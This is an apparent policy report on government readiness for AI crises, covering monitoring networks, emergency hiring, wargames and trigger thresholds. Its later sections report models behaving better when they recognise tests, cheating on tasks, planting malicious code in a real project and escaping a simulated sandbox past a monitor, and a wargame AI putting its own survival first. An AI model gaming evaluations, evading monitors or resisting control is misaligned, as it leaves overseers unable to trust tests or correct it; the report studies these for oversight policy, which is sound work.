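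But the half-finished network located the 2006 explosion within hours. The designers had aimed to reliably detect explosions anywhere down to about a thousand tons of TNT, and this one was smaller. AI monitoring could likewise start with the few companies that train the most capable models, without waiting for every country to join.

Verification was slower and less reliable than detection. Shaking in the ground reveals an explosion, but radioactive gas is the best proof that it was nuclear. In 2006 a station in northern Canada picked up the gas about two weeks after the test. In 2009 the network never found any, and in 2013 the gas took 55 days to reach a station in Japan. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but only once it is in force. That requires ratification by all 44 countries on a list, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Until they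 do, the organisation that runs the network can report an explosion but can't inspect the site. Officials building AI monitoring should agree on access for inspectors at the same time as they agree on instruments, since governments may find it easier to pay for sensors than to let inspectors in.

The network also helps answer the objection that monitoring built now may be designed to detect the wrong thing. Its stations have supplied data for tsunami warnings, tracked radioactive material from Fukushima, and recorded a sound that helped the search for an Argentine submarine lost in 2017. The treaty was not meant for any of these uses, but good instruments run by trained staff tend to be useful beyond their original purpose.

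AI monitoring is more likely to go out of date, however, because better training methods make any computing threshold less effective. It makes sense to spend first on things that would help with almost any danger, such as people who understand the models, access to developers' logs, and the legal protection for whistleblowers that Egan and colleagues recommend. Putting special hardware in every chip would be a much larger investment that relies on one theory of where danger comes from.

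### Hiring experts during a crisis

Most people who understand the latest models work outside government, so a government that hasn't hired them in advance would have to bring them in during the emergency as extra staff, known as surge capacity. The ordinary US hiring system is far too slow for this, and even the faster routes have awkward limits.

| Route | Who can join | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
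| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Usually takes three to six months, excludes AI companies, and the lender can end it at any time |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Can't do work that the agency's regular staff do |
| Schedule A appointment for a "critical hiring need" | Anyone | Lasts at most 60 days in a year |
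| Contract | Companies and their staff | Choosing a company under normal rules can take up to two years, and contractors can't make the government's decisions |

Schedule A is the best of these routes in a sudden crisis, because an agency could conceivably use it within days. Agencies can also skip full competition for a contract when the need is urgent, or redirect experts who already work for them under other contracts.

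New staff need a security clearance before they can see secret information. A Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Some agencies grant interim clearances that save several months, but others restrict people on interim clearances so heavily that they can't do much. Even a person who already has a clearance may wait weeks for another agency to accept it. Only US citizens can get a clearance, which excludes many of the best candidates, since most AI specialists with doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Once cleared, new staff need a badge, a computer and access to the files, which normally takes a few more weeks.

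Under the set-back formula, if finding and clearing the experts took six months and there were no other delays, the trigger threshold would have to be about 32% of the danger level at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If cleared experts could start within a week, it could be about 96%. Faster hiring therefore provides some of the same extra time to respond as a lower threshold, without the extra false alarms.

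### A reserve of experts

The most complete remedy for the United States would be a national reserve of AI experts, similar to military reservists. They would keep their ordinary jobs, get security clearances in advance and train together, perhaps twice a year. A permanent office would choose them, check their conflicts of interest and send them to agencies that needed them. Congress would ideally fund the reserve and give it its own hiring power, though the executive branch could start a smaller version under Schedule A.

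Where the office sits in government would affect who joins. The Energy Department has scientists and laboratories but doesn't normally run emergencies. Homeland Security does, but some researchers at leading AI companies have said they would be less willing to work for it. CAISSI's parent agency knows the subject best but has the least spare capacity. A White House office would attract good people, but the next president could close it.

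With a reserve, governments wouldn't have to keep specialists idle. The top base salary for ordinary federal staff was about $163,000 in 2025, so a standing team of 100 at that rate would cost $16.3 million a year in salaries, more than CAISSI's budget. If 100 reservists each trained for ten days a year at the same rate, their pay would come to about $625,000. First-time Top Secret clearances cost a little over $5,000 each at minimum, or about $500,000 for all 100. The office, travel and exercises would add to this, but the reserve would still be much cheaper than a standing team.

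Some reservists won't be available when they are called. Suppose a crisis needs 40 experts and each reservist has a 50% chance of being free and having no conflict of interest. A reserve of 80 would supply enough people only about half the time, while a reserve of 100 would do so about 98% of the time. These figures assume that each reservist's availability is independent of the others', which is optimistic. A large cyberattack could make every AI company want its security staff at once, so the reserve should draw on many employers and limit how many people come from each.

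A reserve can't replace permanent staff entirely. Somebody in the government has to judge the reservists' work and know enough to disagree with it, and an agency with two AI specialists can't do that for 40 reservists. Federal rules already require this kind of oversight for contractors who do critical work.

### Competing with company salaries

Leading researchers at AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year, and no government will match that. This is a serious problem for any plan that depends on hiring the best-paid people. But Britain's AISI passed 100 technical staff while advertising salaries of up to roughly £145,000. Some people will accept less money for public service, or for the chance to study models from several companies. Governments can also pay for expertise without hiring, as AISI has done by putting more than £15 million into grants for outside research.

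In Washington, instability may be a bigger obstacle to staffing than pay. The Department of Homeland Security recruited about 50 AI specialists in a 2024 hiring drive, and some had left by the following year, including people who accepted the new administration's offer to resign. CAISI lost two directors in four months. Higher pay wouldn't have prevented most of these departures. Before joining a government team, a researcher would reasonably want to know whether it will exist in a year, so a law that fixes the team's status and budget for several years might attract more people than a bonus would.

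### Borrowed staff and AI tools

Borrowing staff from AI companies would save the most time, because they already know how the models work, but they also have the worst conflicts of interest. Many AI researchers own shares in their employers, and US federal employees can't work on matters that affect their own finances. The law relaxes some other rules for people who serve no more than 130 days a year, and lets them keep their company salary, but this ban still applies. An OpenAI employee with OpenAI shares generally couldn't investigate an OpenAI model without a waiver.

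An investigation still needs the developer's own engineers, since nobody else knows the logs and internal systems as well. They can help as witnesses and technicians while outsiders draw the conclusions. Staff from a rival company have the skills and no reason to protect the developer, but they may want to harm it, and the developer won't want them to see its secrets. Nonprofit evaluators and federally funded research centres are a better first choice, although they have fewer experts.

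AI tools can speed up some of the technical work. Models already write most of the code at leading developers, and a small government team could use them to search logs, build tests and draft reports. But they can't grant a security clearance or negotiate access to a company. Suppose a new monitoring office takes 24 months to build, with ten for software and tests and 14 for laws, hiring, clearances and agreements. If AI made the technical work five times as fast, the ten months would shrink to two, but the office would still take 16 months. Governments should therefore start with the legal and personnel work, because later tools will help with it least.

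Relying on AI tools creates a new weakness. Britain is spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory gets far more computing for its money, but it will depend on two American companies whose products are among the government's concerns. The American export order of June 2026 cut off one of those companies' newest models for 18 days. An emergency team should keep a second model from another source, preferably running on the government's own machines, and staff who can do the essential checks without either model.

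## Tabletop exercises and wargames of AI crises

Officials can rehearse an AI crisis long before they have the staff and monitoring to handle a real one. In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers and talk through a scripted crisis. A wargame adds opponents, whose choices change what happens next. Organisers have run hundreds of both on AI, and the results are the closest thing to evidence of how a government would spend its time in an AI emergency.

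### How a RAND exercise runs

The largest series of exercises with published results is RAND's "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the definition. Girven, one of RAND's organisers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 players for each two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports that the total number of runs is in the hundreds.

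*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which 10 to 16 people play the president's senior security advisers, such as the secretaries of state and the treasury. Players don't have to prepare. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss their aims, the options their staff have drawn up, and what to recommend to the president.

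In the second turn, the players get new information, usually bad news, and repeat the same steps. They then look back at their first decisions, and some groups also discuss what people could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage. A note-taker records which issues were central to the arguments and which tools and plans the players wished they had. RAND's analysts compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario.

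RAND writes the second turn beforehand, so even an excellent decision in the first turn can't prevent it. The exercise can therefore show what a group argues about, what information it asks for and which tools it finds missing, but not whether its decisions would work. It also covers only part of the response delay, mainly the time spent deciding and some of the time spent obtaining authority, because someone has already detected the problem when the meeting starts and the participants don't have to carry out their decisions.

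### Arguing over who did it

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. It opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

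In all four runs, the players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspect | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to deter China elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks |

A government can't easily threaten China over Taiwan and ask for its help against a rogue AI in the same week. Acting on a wrong guess about the culprit would therefore waste time and could also rule out the right response. The players learn the answer after a week only because the exercise is scripted that way. After the Hugging Face breach, it took five days to establish whose agents had attacked, even with OpenAI identifying its own models. If the culprit kept quiet, investigators could need much longer.

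The players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Such measures are good candidates for pre-set triggers because officials could start them before knowing who was responsible. The players called them "no-regret" options, though isolating a data centre hurts everyone who relies on it.

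Players also found that they lacked the tools to do what they wanted. Every group wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines but doubted that the United States could. Players didn't know which infrastructure was most exposed, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet connections that everyone would need to coordinate a response.

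The players asked for a team that could analyse an unfamiliar model quickly, procedures for targeted shutdowns, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing. Two groups also wanted a plan for talking to the public but couldn't agree on what it should say, an argument officials would do better to have in an exercise than during an attack. Some players would have encouraged civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others thought people might destroy equipment that responders needed.

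### Senior officials without an agreed threshold

The players in Europe were closer to the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

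In the scenario, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor has an equally capable model with few safeguards and weights that anyone can download, so any influence ministers had over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use.

Nobody had agreed in advance when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, so the officials spent time debating whether they were in one instead of responding. This is the most direct support for pre-set thresholds in any of the AI exercises. But none of the three groups had a threshold, so they could not be compared with a group that did. Such a group might have spent just as long arguing about whether the attacks had crossed it, especially since the officials could not reliably test the model themselves and depended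 on its developer's account of the risks.

The government's investment in FlowGPT made the decision even harder, because acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. More information would not have solved that problem, but a threshold might have given ministers political cover, since they could say they were following a rule they had adopted before they knew whom it would affect.

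The officials also couldn't tell which systems to protect first, because their agencies had never assessed how exposed critical infrastructure was to such attacks. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis. Assessments and negotiations like these take months, so the officials couldn't have completed them during the meeting.

### When players think they are out of time

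Another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, involves no attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

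The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant "short-circuiting" the government's normal processes. Those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Both views depended on technical claims the players needed to judge, including China's timetable and whether the company really had AGI.

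Players only make recommendations, so none of them actually bypassed a lawyer or an agency. But real leaders would plausibly take such shortcuts if they believed time had run out. The US government arguably did so in June 2026, when it stretched export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models. A law passed beforehand would give leaders a fast, legitimate way to act.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, the largest set of runs with published results. In the scenario, Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players argued over whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The capability they ranked highest was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would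 be just as useful against a natural epidemic.

A smaller exercise in Washington in April 2025 dealt with a loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how participants played American agencies and foreign governments, with ambiguous intelligence about a possible incident at a leading AI developer. Signs of foreign interference then added to the confusion. One participant, Peter Huang, said that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. Both remarks seem right, so it makes sense to prepare general tools, such as a way to verify intelligence from inside a company, rather than a detailed script for each scenario.

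### What players did and what they asked for

| Exercise | What players did | What players asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Tied their response to who was to blame, and tried to use shutdown tools they doubted existed | Fast analysis of AI models, targeted shutdowns, backups, a channel to China |
| Two Moonshots | Tied their response to how much time they thought was left | Ways to check technical claims, a framework for working with AI companies |
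| Viral Uplift | Argued over whether to restrict models or pursue particular attackers | Disease surveillance and early warning |
| RAND Europe | Debated whether they faced a crisis | Escalation thresholds, independent testing, agreements that can start quickly |

The middle column is better evidence than the right-hand one. If a group spends its meeting arguing over whom to blame, that shows how such meetings can go, but its request for a team to settle the question is an opinion about a remedy nobody has tried. Players could also ask for things without weighing them against other spending, whereas a finance ministry would have to choose between a shutdown system and a disease laboratory.

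Even the middle column has little information about speed in hours or minutes. Smith and colleagues report what the groups discussed but not how long they spent on each subject. A note-taker could time each discussion with little extra effort.

### Longer games about the race to build AI

Some wargames cover years of AI development, with players on competing sides. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, in which teams lead governments or technology companies racing toward advanced AI. According to the *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed the game so that decision-makers could test their assumptions. The game has five versions, including an online game and an educational board game.

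Facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years report three recurring patterns: races between the teams were destabilising, cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments. These patterns may help explain why a government might be slow to act. But the designers built the game around a race and also meant it to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so players were likely to conclude that races are dangerous.

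The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs games based on its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI becomes better than people at AI research and then at everything else by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes playing the AI in one of these games with about a dozen people. Others played the US president, the president's chief of staff and, in one case, the whole AI safety community. A dice roll decided the AI's values. It wasn't evil, but it had to put its own survival above the good of humanity if the two conflicted.

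Each half-hour round of that game represents a few months. If a round covers three months, each day lasts 20 seconds. At that pace, players can explore whether governments would agree to slow down at all, but not whether an official could reach a data centre's manager at 2 a.m. RAND's exercises are closer to real time because each turn represents roughly one meeting. Real leaders would meet many times, though, and their staff would keep working between meetings.

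Another participant played two AI Futures games. In one, an unusually cautious American government led an international pause and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the cautious country but had too little leverage to get a pause, and the AIs won easily. That game began about nine months before AI became superhuman, which left China little time to negotiate. The American developers also failed to detect the AI's ambitions, because they tested for blatant misbehaviour that the AI player had no intention of committing.

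Two games can't show that a pause would work or that only the US could arrange one, because the organisers decided which government would be cautious, when the clock would start and how much computing power each side had. The game master has to rule on the spot whether a clever plan succeeds, and one player who enjoyed the game wished the rulings were more accurate. These games are most useful for finding moves that nobody had considered, which analysts can then examine by other means.

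### How much the games can prove

Robot Insurgency shows how much depends on who takes part. Smith and colleagues publish a breakdown of the players, which gives the following totals.

| Run | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 33 | 50 |

Two thirds of the players were analysts, and 11 of the 17 officials played in a single run. Analysts' uncertainty about how the government would shut down a fleet of robots is weak evidence of a gap in its plans, but officials' uncertainty is stronger evidence. Doubts about shutdowns came up in all four runs, including the one with only officials, so the gap is probably real. Players may still have been unaware of secret plans, or unable to mention them.

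The players may also have been quicker to recommend drastic action than a real cabinet would be. RAND started with people whose offices work on AI policy, then added those who had expressed an interest in the subject or whom its own experts recommended. People who agree to spend two hours on a robot uprising probably take the danger more seriously than their colleagues. The absence of real consequences could have the same effect, because a player who shuts down the power grid doesn't have to answer for the harm to hospital patients.

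Four runs is also a small sample. Even if only half of all possible groups would let their response depend on blame, four out of four would do so about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and more often if the groups resembled each other. RAND also changed the scenario and the options slightly between runs, so the runs weren't exact repeats.

Organisers of these exercises tend to have views of their own, and whoever writes the scenario decides which problems the players will meet. Donors to RAND's centre include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both of whom have long funded work on catastrophic AI risk, though RAND gives donors no influence over its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to design exercises from which officials concluded that governments need independent technical testers, a service the institute itself provides. These connections don't make the conclusions wrong, and the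 officials may well have reached them anyway.

Discussion workshops have a similar weakness. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a one-day workshop in March 2025 where about 30 people, including Canadian security officials, considered five possible futures, from a stall in AI progress to a rogue superintelligence. Participants received a background paper in advance. The report's main messages draw on both their discussion and the published literature, but an appendix describes the discussion separately, which helps readers see where each idea came from.

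Military wargamers have long known that an organiser can spoil a result. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, a retired general playing the enemy sank 16 warships in a surprise attack. The controllers restored the fleet and restricted what he could do next, and the American side won. RAND is open about the fixed plot of its two-turn exercise, but that plot also leaves players little room to surprise the designers.

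The most common misuse of a game is to treat its plot as a prediction. Lawson (2026) makes this complaint in *The Day After 2* about reports that AI executives are rehearsing for a catastrophe. Lawson argues that in 30 years of cybersecurity debates, journalists have treated such scenarios, and the fact that serious people worry about them, as evidence of the threat. Curi did report that many industry insiders expect a major event within six to 12 months, but that is their forecast, not a result of any exercise. Lawson's point is good, and RAND's organisers would agree with part of it, since they describe their aim as preparedness, not prediction. The case for expecting AI incidents should rest on events like the Hugging Face breach.

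### Comparing groups with and without a plan

None of these series appears to have compared groups that had a prepared plan with groups that didn't. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because players constantly ask for plans and nobody has measured how much time a plan would save them. Smith and colleagues intend to move in this direction, and in future runs may let players identify the attacker quickly or give them finished playbooks to criticise. Players' criticism will improve the playbooks, but won't show whether they help unless other groups play the same scenario without them.

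Medicine has already done this kind of experiment. In a trial that Alexander Arriaga and colleagues published in 2013, 17 operating-room teams handled 106 simulated emergencies, such as a patient's heart stopping. Each team had a checklist for some of the emergencies and worked from memory in others. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with a checklist and 23% without one. Researchers can make comparisons in crisis games too. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran a game with 580 players and varied whether each group had a secret way to disable the other side's nuclear command systems.

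An AI version could randomly assign half the groups a short playbook containing a threshold, a list of contacts and a named person in charge. The organisers would time how long each group took to agree on its first action. The number of groups they need on each side, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly

groups per side = 16 × (spread between groups / time saved)²

where the spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how much groups normally differ. Suppose groups without a plan take 40 minutes on average, with a spread of 15 minutes. If a playbook saves 15 minutes, the organisers need 16 groups on each side, or 32 runs. RAND ran 52 exercises in about a year, so this is feasible. If the playbook saves only five minutes, they need 288 runs, which would take more than five years at that pace, and a saving that small may not be worth finding.

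Scoring groups only on speed would reward bad plans, since groups whose playbook was to shut everything down would respond very quickly. Independent experts who don't know which groups had the playbook should therefore score the decisions too. This is harder than in surgery, where doctors already know the right steps. Some groups should also face a crisis that the playbook fits badly, such as a biological attack when it was written for a cyberattack. If those groups did worse than groups with no plan, the organisers would have measured the false confidence that critics of planning fear.

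### Exercises that changed a real plan

No published AI exercise has clearly changed a government's plan so far, though the series are young and any changes could be secret. The effects of such exercises can be modest, as with a series RAND ran for a Pentagon board in 1995 on attacks against computer networks. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* credits that series with sharpening the government's attention to the subject and starting coordination with industry. Those effects are useful but fall short of a changed plan, and they are RAND's own assessment of its exercises.

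Other fields have clearer cases. A rehearsal led American stock exchanges to agree on a common reopening procedure, and Britain's 2016 flu exercise produced a draft law that saved time in 2020. A South Korean official who helped lead the December 2019 pneumonia drill said it saved a lot of time in developing a COVID-19 test.

Proud Prophet, a secret American wargame held in June 1983, may be the most dramatic case. The secretary of defence and the country's top military officer took part and followed the actual strategy for a war with the Soviet Union. The game ended in a nuclear exchange that killed half a billion people. Paul Bracken, a strategist who was involved, later wrote that the game led officials to drop several ideas, including the hope that limited nuclear strikes would make Moscow back down. His account is the main source for this, and Washington had other reasons to rethink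 its strategy in the 1980s.

In each of these cases, some participants were responsible for the arrangements they were testing. RAND's AI exercises have mostly brought together people who would advise on a response, and they often had no existing plan to test. The main product of these exercises is a public report, which no official has to act on.

AI developers may already be doing better, since OpenAI runs exercises for its own teams. But talking through a scenario would not have revealed the fault that made OpenAI's automatic shutdown fail on 20 September 2026. Finding a fault like that takes a live drill, in which someone orders a stop to a real training job and checks that it has stopped.

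Developers and governments could run joint exercises in which the engineers who receive alerts at night and the officials they are supposed to notify play themselves, using the real contact list and the real rule for pausing a model. If nobody answered the first number on the list, participants would find out during the exercise and could correct it the next day.

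## False alarms, missed alarms and gamed thresholds

Most crisis exercises begin after somebody has noticed the danger, so they don't test whether a trigger fires when it should. Among real triggers, China's 2016 stock market halt helped to set itself off, and the pandemic bonds paid out late. People can also provoke a trigger on purpose, avoid the test that would set it off, or rewrite the trigger.

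### Missiles that did not exist

Nuclear warning systems have produced the most dangerous false alarms on record. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine can arrive sooner. Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, wrote that a president would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | What exposed the error |
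|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | 1,400 Soviet missiles | Simulated data in the live computer system | Satellites and radars had detected no launches |
| 3 June 1980 | Soviet missiles, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty chip | The sensors had detected nothing, and command centres had different numbers |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Probably sunlight reflecting off clouds | The duty officer doubted it, and ground radars saw nothing |

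The 1979 false alarm was convincing because the data came from a simulation of a full-scale attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that the same attack appeared at several command centres, so it did not look like a local fault. But one computer fed them all, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack. Kimball (2019) reports that American bombers and missile forces went on full alert and the emergency command plane took off. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks, took eight minutes to conclude that the alarm was false.

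*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, gives the fullest account of the 1980 alarm. At 2:26 a.m., screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. The duty officer sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Within minutes, staff at all the command centres had decided that the data were wrong. A faulty chip had been putting twos in place of zeros in a message that NORAD sent constantly to test its lines. When engineers reproduced the fault three days later, it caused another false alarm, and the crews started their engines again.

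In one of these incidents, an aide phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and woke him to report an attack. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when the aide called back to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Kimball dates the incident to June 1980, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates it to November 1979.

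In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether an American missile attack reported by satellite was real. He reported a false alarm, reasoning that the Americans would not start a war with only five missiles and that the satellite system was new. Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation anyway, so it is hard to know how close the false alarm came to starting a war.

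### Fast actions that nobody can undo

Starting a bomber's engines uses some fuel and deprives the crew of some sleep. Hart and Goldwater thought it prudent, because crews would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and many more decisions would have been needed before a war began. Time reported that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that the computers would sometimes give misleading information, but that nobody would take irreversible action on ambiguous computer data.

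The American procedure had three stages, each involving more senior people than the last. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the second stage. Two came from computer faults, one from a falling rocket body and one from a Soviet training launch. None reached the third stage, which includes the president. If the second stage had launched missiles automatically, any of the four could have started a nuclear war.

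Even a rare misfire becomes likely over a long enough period. If an automatic trigger has a 1% chance of misfiring each year, the chance of at least one misfire in 50 years is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39%

A false alarm hardly matters when a trigger pauses a test, but it matters a great deal when the trigger deletes the only copy of a model, cuts a hospital's power or counterattacks a country that investigators have wrongly blamed for a rogue AI.

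Waiting can also be irreversible, since nobody can recall a model that has copied itself to thousands of machines. Planners therefore have to ask what they could still undo if they were wrong to act or wrong to wait. Isolating a suspect system can be reversed after a false alarm and can help contain a real threat, so it is a better automatic action than a counterattack.

### Whether people stop listening

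People who hear frequent false alarms may learn to ignore real ones. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly with American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed more people in places with more false alarms. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. In a 2015 telephone survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues, people in counties with more false alarms were also less likely to take protective action.

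JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and reported in 2019 that a county's false alarm record did not predict whether residents would take shelter. People who thought more of the warnings were false were more likely to say they would take shelter.

Deaths are better evidence than survey answers, since people can overstate how sensibly they behave. Still, places with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't adjust for. Even taken at face value, their result suggests that people still respond, but somewhat less.

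An AI alert would go to paid staff, who may behave differently. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were real. If staff did the same in the earlier base-rate example, where 15% of alarms were real, they would act on only about 14 of the 90 dangerous models that the test caught. A rule that pauses a model by default avoids much of this problem, because the pause takes effect even if tired staff do nothing.

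It also helps to tell people how likely the danger is. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide whether to salt roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms made little difference, but giving the probability of freezing improved their decisions. An AI monitor could send an estimated probability with each alert, provided someone checks the estimates against what investigators later find.

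### Models that recognise a test

Missed alarms are harder to study than false ones because people may not notice them. For AI, one growing cause of missed alarms is that models can detect when someone is testing them.

In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). A model can consider this without acting differently, but Anthropic's own audit linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did little to estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

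In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When a line at the start of the instructions identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a trigger set at a 10% cheating rate would not fire in an obvious test, even if the model cheats in about a third of runs elsewhere.

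A good test result is also less reassuring if models can recognise that they are being tested. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. A model that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models often recognise the test and behave well, so that the test catches only 30% of them, that chance rises to about 8%.

The opposite problem arises when a model does something harmful because it believes the situation is fake. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during one of the institute's hacking tests. In replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks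 it is in a simulation. This will produce some false alarms, but the July attack shows that a model can mistake real targets for simulated ones. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of training or because the models knew they were being tested.

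### Weaker monitors and outgrown tests

Monitoring a model in ordinary use avoids some of these problems, but it too is getting harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several of the properties monitors depend on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

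Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that would take the student about six minutes. In such cases, there is no written reasoning for a monitor to check.

The institute also asked models to break out of a simulated isolated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps, which supports putting several barriers in a model's way.

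In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, outside reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models' own misbehaviour posed a low risk of catastrophe in July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the danger if it grew. They worked only from the company's internal report, so they could not try out the methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* had listed among its limitations that models might recognise tests without this being noticed.

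METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold, although the risk of catastrophe was low. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. If the July models had already crossed it, the alarm came almost four months late, long enough for time horizons to double at the current pace.

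A test can also become too easy to measure progress. Once models solve nearly every task, a much stronger model scores about the same as a strong one. Cotra noted in March that the benchmark behind METR's time horizons was nearly saturated, so it could hardly distinguish between the best models. A trigger should therefore specify what happens when its test becomes too easy. Evaluators could treat a near-perfect score as a warning until they have a harder test, but building one takes time and money.

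### Avoiding, rewording and provoking a trigger

A trigger that depends on a measurement gives people a reason not to measure. In March 2020, President Trump said he would prefer to keep passengers aboard a cruise ship with COVID-19 cases off California, because bringing them ashore would raise the national case count. He left the decision to health officials, and the passengers came ashore. An AI developer facing an expensive pause has a similar incentive, and can quietly test late or with little effort.

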